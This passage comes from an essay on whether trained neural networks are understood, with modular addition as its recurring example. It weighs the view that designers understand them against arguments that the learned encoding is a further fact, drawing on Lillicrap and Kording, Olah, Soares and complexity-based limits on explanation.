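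Treating the retrieval method as a solved problem is reasonable for a database, because somebody designed the query language and wrote a manual for it. Nobody did this for a trained network. Its way of retrieving information came out of training together with the information, so someone who wants to know how it arrives at an answer has to study the retrieval method too. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that we do not know all the contents, but they treat the form as if it were already understood.

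According to Princeton University's *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, language models are trained on tens of terabytes of text, and the resulting models are on the order of gigabytes. A model about a thousand times smaller than its training text cannot contain a plain copy of it. It has to keep some things, drop others and combine what is similar, and there are many ways to do that. Guest and colleagues accept that networks compress their data. But a compression scheme is a method of encoding, so anyone who does not know the scheme is missing knowledge of how the model encodes information, as well as the data.

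Someone can know how even the small addition network is trained and run without knowing how it adds. It learned to answer thousands of sums that were not in its training data, so it cannot have looked those answers up. The data did not determine its method either. When Zhong and colleagues changed how attention worked, networks trained on the same task combined their two inputs differently, though researchers still disagree about how fundamental the difference is.

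The picture of a data store fits the early part of training, when the addition network relied on memorised answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when networks of this kind switch to a general solution, their internal complexity typically falls, as if they were replacing a large collection of examples with something more compact. It argues that this switch is hard to explain if models only memorise. Large language models probably both memorise and generalise, since they can recite particular passages and also handle sentences that nobody has written before, but how much they do of each needs to be investigated.

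### What a network could compute

Guest and colleagues also write that neural networks "can only but provide correlations". Two mathematical results that seem to refute this prove less than people sometimes think.

The first is universal approximation. Take any continuous function f on a bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error ε, however small. Then there is a network with one layer of units between input and output whose result N(x) satisfies

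|N(x) − f(x)| < ε

for every x in that range. It is easy to see why this holds when there is one input. Three units can produce a small triangular bump:

r(x) − 2r(x − 1) + r(x − 2)

This bump is zero up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, returns to zero at x = 2 and stays there. By placing such bumps side by side and choosing their heights, one can match any function at the whole numbers and join the points with straight lines. For f(x) = x², this gives 6.5 at x = 2.5, halfway between 4 and 9, whereas the correct value is 6.25. Bumps a tenth as wide reduce the largest error from 0.25 to 0.0025.

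However, a network built in this way is a lookup table. It stores the function's value at many points and fills in the gaps, roughly as someone who thinks of networks as databases would expect. Universal approximation concerns which outputs a network can produce from which inputs, so it does not show that networks go beyond stored data.

The second result is that transformers can be Turing complete, meaning that they can carry out any algorithm that a computer can, given unlimited time and memory. The result applies to transformers that run repeatedly and read back what they have written, because a single forward pass has a fixed number of steps. This result does concern methods, and it shows that neural networks are not limited in principle to simple statistics. But ordinary programming languages are also Turing complete, and we can't tell from that what a particular program does.

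Both results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The network with modulus 113 can represent the circle method, but when Nanda and colleagues trained it on too few pairs, it still could not answer the remaining pairs by the end of training.

So the case against "only correlations" has to rest on what researchers find in trained networks. In modular addition, one of the two numbers alone gives no information about the answer, because for any a, each of the 113 answers occurs for exactly one b. A network that relied on correlations between single inputs and answers would do no better than guessing. If "correlation" meant any regularity that a model fits to examples, the circle method would count too, but so would any other method the model could learn.

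### Who benefits from the mystery

Guest and colleagues offer an error theory (an explanation of how people come to believe something false) for common claims that neural networks are mysterious. They argue that "understanding" has no technical meaning in these claims, and that the word supports a narrative that sells artificial intelligence by mystifying it. This is plausible, because a product sounds powerful if its own makers cannot understand it, and the people who describe AI this way include the heads of companies that sell it. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, quotes Amodei's estimate that people understand "maybe" 3% of how neural networks work.

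But commercial interests also favour the opposite claim. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in a 2023 briefing on AI, and later the British Parliament in a written statement, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book warning of catastrophe from AI. The firm was arguing against advocates of safety guidelines, who had cited the problem to support their case. Researchers at leading AI companies who work on understanding models publicly denied that the problem had been solved.

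People with nothing to sell also say that networks are poorly understood. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) makes this claim and criticises the concentration of research in a few private firms that allow outsiders little access. The Algorithmic Bridge blames the pursuit of profit for the small budgets of researchers trying to understand networks better. These critics think the industry has too little interest in understanding its products, which is nearly the opposite of Guest and colleagues' diagnosis.

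Demichelis discusses a proposal by Fabio Paglieri that people should ask who gains from AI systems as well as how they work. Both questions are worth asking, but answering one does not answer the other. If a company benefits from a claim, that is a reason to check it. No company has a financial stake in whether the addition network's makers knew about the circles before they analysed it, and anyone can check whether they did.

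### Two senses of "mechanism"

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the word "mechanism". When Guest and colleagues say that we know the mechanistic structure of networks, they mean the structure that engineers specified: units, connections and arithmetic. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use the word differently. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of their field, follows Bechtel and Abrahamsen in defining a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation.

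Whether that definition supports Guest and colleagues depends on which function is being explained. Neurons are parts, multiplication and addition are operations, and layers are a form of organisation, so if the function is to turn the input numbers into the output numbers, the engineers' description is complete. If the function is to add modulo 113, an explanation has to identify the parts that contribute to adding, which are the circles, the step that combines two positions and the final sum of cosines.

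"Understanding" is ambiguous in a similar way. A blog post in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, responds to the remark that nobody understands large AI models by asking what it would mean to understand one. People can avoid some of the disagreement by saying what they want to know. Anthropic's researchers and Guest and colleagues agree that engineers can explain how a network calculates its output. But engineers could not say, before any analysis, which ten directions out of 512 the addition network depends on. Someone who accepts both points and still calls the first kind of knowledge "understanding the model" is making a choice about words.

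The claim that only the data remains unknown implies that once we know a network's structure, purpose and target, there is nothing left to learn about its method. The addition network proves this wrong at Marr's middle level. Guest's own earlier work is also hard to reconcile with the claim. *On logical inference over brains, behaviour, and artificial neural networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) examines how scientists infer what a model represents and which algorithm it carries out, often from its performance on a task, and then extend their conclusions to the brain. The paper's criticism of this reasoning has force because systems can perform alike and work differently, so knowing what a network achieves leaves open how it does so.

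Guest and colleagues have a much stronger case when they object to drawing grand conclusions from ignorance. Ignorance of how a network works is not evidence that it is conscious, although some people reason that language models might be conscious because nobody knows how they work. For some time, nobody knew how the addition network worked either, and that gave no reason to think it was conscious. If consciousness depends on which algorithms a system carries out, as some philosophical theories hold, ignorance of the algorithms could leave the question open, but it would not make consciousness more likely.

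However, explaining the arithmetic may do little to stop people from sensing a mind. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) finds this remedy insufficient because people readily respond to computers as social partners even when they know they are dealing with machines.

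## The view that the training recipe can be understood and the learned encoding cannot

Guest and colleagues argue that people understand neural networks because people designed them. In 2019, the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording drew a different conclusion from the same knowledge of how networks are built and trained. They think people can understand how a network learns, but should not expect to understand what it has learned in the same way.

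### A short recipe and a long result

Their argument runs as follows.

1. A researcher can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code.
2. After training, the network has millions of weights, which hold its knowledge of many kinds of object.
3. To understand a system, people need a compact description of it.
4. Most of what a capable network knows comes from the world, and the world does not compress into a compact description.
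5. So the code is far easier to understand than the trained network.

Reading out a network's ten million weights at one per second would take almost four months, and the listener would still not know how the network recognises a dog. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the same is true of brains, whose rules for development and learning may be much simpler than the connections that result, or than a list of what each neuron responds to. They would therefore like neuroscientists to spend more time studying development and learning.

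They illustrate the third step with games. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but nobody has to study them all, because they reduce to three rules. In one familiar version, a player completes a line if possible, otherwise blocks the opponent's line if necessary, and otherwise takes the centre, then a corner, then any square. Anyone who knows these rules understands a good deal about how to play.

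Even here, the short description is not quite complete. Suppose your opponent opens in a corner, you take the centre, and your opponent takes the opposite corner. Following the third rule, you take a corner. Your opponent blocks your line by taking the last corner, which creates two threats, and you lose. Another rule can prevent this, but it makes the description longer.

Go has short rules for legal moves, but nobody knows a short set of rules for playing well. Lillicrap and Kording think most of what capable networks learn has no known short description either. A network that recognises everyday objects has to encode what cats, kettles and traffic lights look like, and no formula derives the look of a kettle from the look of a cat.

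Lillicrap and Kording argue that a few quantities cannot describe a network the way temperature and pressure describe a gas, because the weights of a network, unlike the particles of a gas, are not interchangeable. If someone shuffled the weights of an image classifier at random, their average and spread would stay the same, but the classifier would no longer recognise anything.

This is a good argument against averages, but a short description need not be an average. The five frequencies of the network that adds modulo 113 are not averages over its weights, and they explain much of how it adds. Lillicrap and Kording concede that researchers may yet find a description of this sort for a trained network, in an intermediate language between the individual weights and the behaviour, that people can follow.

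### The data are part of the recipe

The 100 lines of code specify the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, but they only point to the fourth part of the training recipe, the photographs used as data. If understanding requires a compact description, then people do not fully understand the recipe either, because nobody has a compact description of the data. The view that the recipe can be understood therefore applies only to the other three parts.

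The addition network is an exception because its data are as simple as its code. One line of code generates all the pairs, and another picks the training pairs at random. Anyone who runs the whole script with the same software and random starting values should get the same weights, so the script is a very short and complete description of the trained network. But it does not help explain how the network adds, because it contains nothing about circles. So a short description may be necessary for understanding, as Lillicrap and Kording claim, but it is not enough.

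### Studying the recipe instead

In a 2016 talk, *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, Tal Yarkoni considered the common claim that researchers still understand very little about the representations that biological and artificial neural networks learn. He found this "mysterian" view surprising because the people who express it often understand a great deal about the systems they study. He also found it troubling because, if it is true, they have little hope of ever understanding what networks learn. He suggested that the most productive research might "largely sidestep" questions about information content and concentrate on architectures and algorithms.

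Kording had already moved toward this view in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016). The paper observed that neuroscientists had concentrated on the details of neural codes and circuits, whereas machine learning engineers mostly did without designed codes and let a network optimise a cost function (another name for the loss). It proposed that the brain also optimises cost functions, which differ between brain areas and change as the brain develops. In 2019, Blake Richards and colleagues argued that neuroscientists should pay more attention to three components that engineers specify by design: objective functions, learning rules and architectures. They did not include data, presumably because nobody designs them.

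This is sensible advice about where to look first, and it works for many questions. Nanda and colleagues could find out by retraining alone which settings gave their addition network its sudden jump in test accuracy, but they needed to know about circles to see the new method forming before the jump.

"Algorithm" is also ambiguous in Yarkoni's proposal. It could mean the learning algorithm, such as gradient descent, which researchers can study without asking what the activations represent. It could also mean the algorithm that the trained network carries out, which they usually can't study that way. Marr puts that algorithm at the same level as the representation, and a researcher who ignored the representation in the addition network would see multiplications and sums but no angles.

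Philosophers and neuroscientists have had a similar debate about whether networks explain the visual system, which some networks predict remarkably well. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, count Lillicrap and Kording and Richards and colleagues among those who think that networks can explain it. If the explanation is the short, high-level code, a network can explain vision even though nobody can follow its weights. Colaço and colleagues advise people to say which phenomenon they want explained and which part of the model is meant to explain it. For example, the recipe might explain why a visual system has a certain kind of organisation without explaining how it recognises a particular face.

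### What has been proved about short explanations

Two recent papers formalize the idea that capable networks cannot be described briefly. Both use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. A one-line program can print "01" a million times, so that string has low complexity. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will print it.

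Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that, apart from comparatively small terms,

S + L ≥ K

Here K is the average complexity of the right output for a given input. S is the average surprisal, in bits, of the right output under the model, so a higher S means worse performance. L is the length in bits of an explanation that would let someone compute the model's behaviour to any precision.

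Suppose the input is a list of 10,000 names and the correct output is their seven-digit telephone numbers, which were assigned at random. Each number takes about 23.25 bits, so K is about 232,500. A model that has learned none of the numbers can have a very short explanation, "it picks digits at random", because S is also about 232,500. For a model that gives every number correctly, S is zero, so a complete explanation must include the whole directory in some form, which takes about 232,500 bits, or 29,000 characters at eight bits each.

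Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should give up on completely faithful explanations of capable systems and instead explain the parts that matter for a particular use. The limit is more severe for some tasks than for others. The shortest program for an output is never much longer than the output, so the inequality requires little if a model's outputs are short, but a great deal if they are long, as images are, or if the answers to a huge number of questions count as one output.

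In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) proves that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from it on some input. This is almost true by definition, because an explanation that matched the model on every input would be the same function and have the same complexity. The theorem allows the differences to be rare and small. The tic-tac-toe rules, for example, work in most games and fail in a few. Rao also shows that an explanation restricted to one region of inputs can be far simpler than an explanation of the whole model.

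Both theorems concern which outputs a model gives, not how it computes them. Rao defines an explanation as a function from inputs to outputs. By this definition, if a network gets every sum right, "(a + b) mod 113" is a perfect and extremely short explanation of its answers, but it doesn't explain how the network represents numbers. Conversely, a complete account of the answers about telephone numbers has to be long, even if the network stores every number in the same simple way.

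### Long contents in a simple form

Lillicrap and Kording may be right that the world does not compress, but it follows only that a full description of what a capable network has learned must be long. The network could still encode what it has learned in a simple form, which is the main weakness in their argument.

An encoding can be simple even when the content it stores is not, as ordinary text files show. The ASCII table, a standard from the 1960s, assigns a seven-digit binary number to each of 128 characters, so "Cat" becomes 1000011 1100001 1110100. A novel of a million characters takes up seven million binary digits in this encoding, and nobody could reconstruct it from a summary of a page or two. Yet the table fits on one page, and it would be no longer if the file held a thousand novels. With the table, someone who has never read the novel can decode any passage of what would otherwise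 be a string of seven million ones and zeros, and can find and correct a misspelled name.

A neural network might encode its knowledge of cats, kettles and traffic lights in a similarly uniform way. If so, people could understand the encoding without knowing everything the network has learned, even though facts about kettles cannot be derived from facts about cats.

Lillicrap and Kording could reasonably answer that a committee fixed the ASCII table before anyone used it to store a novel, whereas training produces a network's encoding scheme and its contents together. The loss formula does not reward a network for storing different facts in the same way. In the worst case, the network would be like a novel with a different cipher for every sentence, and learning one cipher would not help with the next.

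A telephone directory consists of entries, plus a procedure for looking them up. A Go-playing network cannot simply look up its moves, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. Much of what it has learned is how to work out a good move, so its knowledge and its algorithm are hard to separate. If good play really requires thousands of unrelated considerations, the algorithm itself will be long and irregular. The complexity of the world doesn't establish whether networks use such algorithms, so researchers have to examine the networks to find out.

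### Solutions that happen to work

Stephen Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) studies systems much simpler than ordinary neural networks. One is a grid of black and white cells in which each row determines the next. Every position in the grid uses one of two rules, and the choice of rule serves as a weight. To train the grid, Wolfram's program repeatedly changes one choice at random and keeps the change if the result is no worse.

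In one experiment, the program had to find a grid whose pattern survives for exactly 50 steps and then dies out. It found many solutions, most of which seemed to follow no plan. A person can solve the problem by putting a single cell with the second rule in the right place, but training normally doesn't find this solution.

Another experiment used a function known as rule 30, which takes three binary digits and has a simple formula:

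(x + y + z + yz) mod 2

Wolfram used an equivalent formula to construct a grid that computes the function in steps a reader can follow. The smallest possible grids and those produced by training were much smaller than his but had no obvious structure. He compares machine learning to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is that those stones happened to fit.

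He explains these results by what he calls computational irreducibility, which means that the only way to find out what some processes do is to run them step by step. He argues that training draws on such processes because there are so many of them, and that we should not expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does. He also thinks that limiting machine learning to understandable solutions would take away much of its power. Chirimuuta's *Prediction vs. Understanding* describes a similar trade-off in neuroscience between how well a model predicts a neural response and how much it helps scientists understand that response.

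Wolfram's experiments support the idea that learned algorithms can be irregular, but they weaken the claim that more compact systems are easier to understand, because his readable grid was larger than the unreadable ones. Compressing a trained network as far as possible might make it harder to understand, just as removing every comment and shortening every name makes a program harder to read. People may need a description with parts they can think about separately, even if it is longer.

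It is much less clear how far his results extend to neural networks. His grids are tiny, and most were trained by random changes rather than by gradient descent. When his program started from a uniform grid and made the best available change at every step, it found what he calls a very "mechanical" solution to the survival problem. The same method got stuck on a different problem. So even in his systems, the training procedure affects how orderly the solution is. Gradient descent with weight decay also produced an orderly solution in the addition network, a method that can be described in half a page.

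It is also hard to tell an irregular solution from an unfamiliar one. Wolfram judges largely by looking at pictures of his grids. Someone who judged the addition network by a picture of its weights might well have found no mechanism either, until they thought to look for waves. A proof that no shorter account exists would be much stronger evidence, but no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general.

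Wolfram also holds that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that let people predict something without running every step. The gas laws describe one such pocket. But he worries that the regularities in a trained network may have nothing to do with how it processes information. A smooth training curve, for instance, is a regularity that is easy to measure, but it does not show how the network recognises a cat.

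### The 2019 claims today

When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, an intermediate language for trained networks was mostly a hope. Researchers have since described parts of trained networks at a level between individual weights and whole behaviours, and have used these descriptions to predict the effects of changing the network. A forum post, *the case for radical optimism about interpretability*, lists early examples from image classifiers, language models and the chess-playing program AlphaZero. One reader replied that such findings are only clues, and that a complete account of a very capable system might be too hard for people to understand, as a leading physicist's concepts of string theory are for most people.

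Some researchers go further and propose the opposite of the pessimistic view. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism". Its strong form holds that people can understand everything that matters for a network's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and suitable tools. A weaker form claims this only for most of the behaviour. Both are conjectures, though the weaker one fits the addition network well. Success with one small network is not much evidence about large ones, and neither is Wolfram's failure to find a plan in his grids.

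Lillicrap and Kording's claims about complete descriptions have held up better. Nobody has published a short set of rules for playing Go well, or an account of everything a large language model has learned. But Colaço and colleagues point out that intelligibility comes in degrees and changes over time, and that scientists have often grown used to ideas that earlier generations found unintelligible. Explaining how a machine adds in terms of quarter turns and sums of cosines would have seemed strange before anyone had seen a machine add that way.

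## The view that the encoding is a further fact to be discovered

Lillicrap and Kording think people can understand how a network learns but should not expect a compact account of what it has learned. Others agree that nobody designed the encoding but treat it as an ordinary unknown, like the structure of a molecule before chemists worked it out. Studying the trained network might reveal the encoding, even though writing the training code does not.

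Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make neural networks practical, stated the first part of this view in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023). When the interviewer objected that people had designed these systems, Hinton answered that they had designed only the learning algorithm, which he compared to designing the principle of evolution. He said the algorithm then interacts with data and produces complicated networks, but "we don't really understand exactly how they do those things".

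The comparison works because in biology, too, knowing how something came about is separate from knowing how it works. William Harvey described how the heart pumps blood around the body in 1628, more than two centuries before Darwin explained how organs could evolve, and nobody can deduce from Darwin's theory which way a heart valve opens. Hinton goes too far when he adds that people know no more about what goes on in a complicated network than in a brain, since they can at least read every activation in the network.

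Amodei contrasts AI models with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to, but when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it used one word rather than another. He calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", which is doubtful, since people took aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. But aspirin acts on a body that nobody built, and it is stranger not to understand something that people built. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* calls this "creation without understanding", but warns against taking the phrase literally, since people made these networks on purpose.

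### A program without its source code

Someone can have a whole mechanism in front of them and still lack information about it. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) illustrates this by comparing a network's weights with a compiled program. When a compiler translates a programmer's text into numbers that a processor can execute, the names of the variables normally disappear. The first two columns below follow Olah's matching of computer parts to network parts, and the third adds what a developer knows before any analysis.

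| Computer | Neural network | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Architecture | How it carries out each operation |
| Compiled program | Weights | Every value |
| Contents of memory | Activations | Every value, for any input |
| Variable | Neuron, or direction among the activations | Little about what it stands for |

Here is a made-up program, as someone might read it from the processor's instructions:

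1. Copy the number at location 200.
2. Subtract 32.
3. Multiply by 5.
4. Divide by 9.
5. Store the result at location 204.
6. If the result is below 3, put a 1 at location 208. Otherwise, put a 0 there.

Anyone who knows the instructions can run this program. If location 200 holds 37, the result is 2.8 and location 208 gets a 1. If it holds 38, the result is 3.3 and location 208 gets a 0. Someone might also recognise the conversion from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and find out that location 200 is connected to a thermometer on a car and location 208 to a light on the dashboard. They would then know that the program warns the driver of ice.

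That person can foresee a fault if a garage fits a thermometer that reports Celsius. On a warm day of 20 °C, the program will compute −6.7 and switch on the ice warning. Someone who knew only the instructions could also calculate −6.7, but would have no reason to think anything was wrong.

Olah makes the same point with the equation y = x + 5, which means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are. Each weight in a network describes how one activation affects a later one, so nobody can interpret the weight without knowing what the two activations represent. He therefore thinks finding a network's variables is arguably the central task of mechanistic interpretability.

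He also explains why testing a network on many inputs is no substitute for reverse-engineering it. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. People who reverse-engineer a program don't try every input, because the code is a finite description that covers all of them. A network's weights are also such a description. Olah expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large program, but points out that people have often managed to understand very large ones. Size alone is therefore a weaker reason for pessimism than Lillicrap and Kording's ten million weights might suggest.

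Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, extends the comparison. A commenter who had discussed his October 2023 piece *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* with him paraphrased his thoughts underneath it. The paraphrase describes people who see compiled code for the first time and don't know that source code exists. They might claim to understand much more than the processor's instructions, because they can recognise the stack, where a program keeps track of the procedures it is in the middle of, and the heap, where it keeps data that has to last longer. They would be right, but almost every program has a stack and a heap, so recognising them is very different from understanding the particular program.

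This example raises a problem for anyone who hopes to understand networks by discovering the general form of their encodings. If researchers established that networks represent features as directions among their activations, they would know where to look, much as someone who knows about the heap does. But they would not know that the addition network places numbers on circles, let alone how it uses the circles to add. Soares wants this more specific knowledge as well.

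### Where the comparison fails

Someone reverse-engineering an ordinary program can usually assume that a person wrote it for a purpose, using habits that programmers share. Finding the source code would settle any argument about what location 200 holds. A trained network's weights have no source code. Olah says in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on* that networks do things no human knows how to program directly, such as classifying images, so people could not simply write the code themselves. The idea that a network's weights correspond to some program people could read is therefore an assumption.

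However, a program can carry out a definite algorithm even if no human wrote it. The philosopher Kathleen Creel gives the example of genetic programming in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020). A computer generates many candidate programs, runs them on a task and keeps the best. It then swaps pieces between them, changes other pieces at random and repeats the process. The result is an ordinary computer program, but it may be long and unintuitive. Creel says that people may know which class of algorithms it belongs to without knowing the algorithm itself, so they still have something to find out.

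The comparison between activations and memory is also imperfect. In ordinary programs, each small block of memory usually holds one thing, partly because processors work most efficiently that way. Olah sees a similar reason for networks to represent features in single neurons, since a rule such as replacing negative numbers with zero applies to each neuron separately. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and he calls these neurons a "really tricky problem".

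For example, suppose the car's program instead stored the temperature, 38, and the car's speed, 60, as their sum, 98, and their difference, −22. Someone who looked at one location at a time would learn little from either number, although adding the two and halving the result gives the temperature. Even two quantities can be mixed in infinitely many ways, and a layer of a language model has thousands of activations.

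### Explanation as compression

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a reason to expect something readable in a network even if there is no source text. Networks succeed on inputs they have never seen, so they must have picked up regularities from their training data, which in turn reflect regularities in the world. Regularities make shorter descriptions possible. For example, one equation and a starting position and speed can replace an endless list of the positions of an idealised pendulum. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that internal structure forms in a network as it learns to generalise, and that researchers can look for this structure.

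Like Lillicrap and Kording, they link understanding to compact description, but they are more hopeful because they focus on what a network can compress rather than what it can't.

Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism remains a conjecture despite this argument. A network that generalises has exploited some regularity, but it may not hold that regularity in a form that people can read.

They also point out that researchers usually observe something in nature and then look for a mathematical description of it. With a neural network, researchers start with a complete mathematical description and do experiments to understand it. They have to propose features they can't see directly, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

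Compression alone does not make a description an explanation, since a zip file is shorter than the document it came from and much harder to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore count a compression as an explanation only if it helps people understand. This is sensible, but it would make defining understanding as compression circular, so another criterion is needed for which descriptions qualify.

### Tests of understanding

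*Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) offers a possible standard for understanding, taken from the philosopher of science Henk de Regt, who builds on remarks by the physicists Heisenberg and Feynman. Scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. An oracle that always predicted correctly but never gave a reason would not meet this standard, and neither would someone who can predict what a network does only by running it. Chirimuuta reports that the neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli applied this standard to their own field in 2015. They remarked that even with complete knowledge of an artificial network and its training, researchers have neither a meaningful understanding of how it works nor an agreed benchmark for one.

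People who regard the encoding as undiscovered have proposed several benchmarks, one of which is predicting what a network will be able to do and how it will fail. Soares complained in 2023 that nobody had managed to predict the specific capabilities of AI systems, or the specific tricks that make them misbehave. Amodei similarly writes that people can find a jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's safeguards, only by trial. The Pizza account of modular addition illustrates what success would look like. Anyone who knows that a network uses the midpoint of two points on a circle can see, without calculating, that it will have trouble with numbers on opposite sides. But people can also make predictions from past trends. Someone might correctly expect next year's model to be better at arithmetic without knowing how any model does it.

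Another benchmark is to explain a behaviour after it has happened, as engineers usually can with a machine they designed. But a plausible explanation may have nothing to do with what happened inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish two ways for an explanation to be faithful to a network. A behaviourally faithful explanation gives the same outputs as the network. An explanatorily faithful one must also have intermediate steps that closely match the network's activations, layer by layer.

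The two small networks that detect whether exactly one switch is on illustrate this. The explanation "it counts the switches and cancels the count if it reaches two" matches the outputs of both. It implies that the two middle units hold 2 and 1 when both switches are on. They do in Network A, but in Network B they hold 0 and 0, so the explanation is wrong about how B works.

Soares also proposes building a network's algorithm by hand. He thinks people who understood how AI systems do things should be able to write small programs for tasks that previously only trained networks could do. He regards the addition network as such a success, because people would have learned a new algorithm from the analysis if nobody had already known the network's way of adding.

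This would be strong evidence, but writing a program that does the same task isn't enough, because a programmer can add modulo 113 in one line without thinking of circles. Someone who fails to build something may also still know its encoding. A person can know the whole ASCII table and be unable to write the novel stored in a text file. Similarly, if a network's ability depends on millions of stored facts, a person might know exactly how the network stores them and be unable to reproduce the ability by hand.

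The remaining benchmark is to change a network's behaviour precisely. In the car's program, replacing 3 with 4 in the last step makes the warning light come on below 39.2 °F instead of 37.4 °F and affects nothing else. Amodei hopes that researchers who can see inside models might block all jailbreaks systematically. His best-known example of a change is less precise. Anthropic strengthened the activity that one of its models used to represent the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to mention the bridge even in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence about what the activity represents, but a precise change would not have affected unrelated conversations. Developers can also change behaviour by retraining, which requires no knowledge of the encoding.

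### Three kinds of transparency

These benchmarks measure different kinds of knowledge, and Creel's three kinds of transparency help separate them. A system has functional transparency if people can know which algorithm it carries out. This is close to Marr's middle level. It has structural transparency if they know how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. For instance, if cosmic rays corrupt a balloon-borne telescope's data, studying the algorithm or the code will not reveal the fault.

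Creel argues that having one kind of transparency does not guarantee having another. She disagrees with the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who suggested that a process would become transparent if it were slowed down until a person could examine every step. Creel replies that people can always trace a program's steps, at least in principle, but may still not understand how the steps work together or how much each contributes. In her view, someone who can follow every neuron's response to an image still lacks functional transparency for the network.

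She applies the term "functional transparency" both to the learning algorithm and to the algorithm that the system learns. Before the analysis, the makers of the addition network had functional transparency for gradient descent but not for the network's method of adding. This difference explains much of the disagreement with Guest and colleagues.

Seeing a consequence without calculating it mainly requires functional transparency. Changing one behaviour and nothing else also requires structural transparency, because a person has to know which numbers to change. Explaining a single strange answer may also require knowing about the run that produced it. A researcher could therefore do well on one benchmark and badly on another, so "nobody understands neural networks" is too crude a summary. Soares does not claim that people understand nothing about networks.

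### Do people learn about minds by building them?

*AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, a post by Soares, opens with the complaint that AI used to be a science. Early researchers tried to develop a theory of how thinking works, he writes, whereas modern engineers mostly build enormous networks and train them on enormous amounts of data without trying to comprehend minds. One reader found it odd to treat these as unrelated, and gave the counterexample of the Wright brothers, who learned about flight by trying to build an aircraft. In 1901 the brothers began to doubt the published data on wings, so they built a wind tunnel and tested more than two hundred wing and airfoil shapes. By early 1902 they had the best aerodynamic data in the world. Another comment under the post compares the complaint to saying that aerodynamics was a science until people started building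 planes.

A reply there rejects the comparison because people know much less about language models than the Wrights knew about flight. It likens machine learning to ancient cookery and medicine, in which people had a collection of useful facts and rules of thumb but no deep account of why they worked. (On this comparison, the present situation has plenty of precedents, contrary to what Amodei says.)

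The objection is right that building produces knowledge. Someone had to train the addition network before anyone could find circles in it. But developers can learn a great deal by building and still not learn about encodings. The Wrights used their measurements to choose better wings, although they had no mathematical theory of how air flows around a wing. Developers who compare hundreds of training runs may likewise learn which settings work best without learning how the models represent numbers.

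### Do the tests ask for too much?

Another commenter on Soares's post objected that people may not need such detailed understanding. To build a network that behaves well in new situations, the commenter argued, they need to know how architecture and training affect its general properties, but not necessarily how to rewrite it as a clean program with nothing wasted. Creel also holds that one kind of transparency can be enough for a particular purpose.

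Programs that people write by hand can fail these tests too. Creel describes two standard cosmology software packages, CLASS and CAMB. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey had to run the same model with both and compare the results to uncover coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed. The people who wrote and used this software had not predicted its failures, and nobody concludes that the software is a mystery to them.

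*AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* answers that people cannot predict or explain, even inelegantly, how particular systems do what they do, so elegance is not the issue. The cosmologists' experience supports this answer. When the two packages disagreed, scientists could look for the faulty step by reading the code, in which programmers had named the quantities. If two language models disagree, researchers first have to find out what the quantities are. In any case, the objection is about whether developers need to know the encoding, and their not needing to know it would be no reason to think that they already do.

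Soares sets a high standard because he is worried about very capable AI systems in situations that nobody has been able to test, where past success may be a poor guide. His example is Newton's mechanics, which made excellent predictions for everything people had observed but would misdirect a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light.

The example also counts against relying too heavily on his tests. Newton's theory would have passed them easily, because people could use it to predict, explain, build and steer, but it failed outside the familiar range. A description of a neural network could fail in the same way. Unlike Newton, however, researchers can choose an unfamiliar input, run the network on it and compare their description with every activation before anyone depends on the result.

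## Whether the encoding can be predicted from the training recipe

Researchers can compare a description of a network's encoding with its activations only after training it. If they could work out the encoding from the training recipe beforehand, the claim that knowing the recipe amounts to understanding the model would be much stronger, at least for anyone who had worked out the encoding.

### What the recipe fixes

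The complete recipe, including the random starting values, fixes the weights and therefore the encoding. But someone can know the recipe without knowing the encoding, just as few people who know the definition of √2 know its thousandth decimal. Predicting an encoding means stating something about it without training the network and looking inside.

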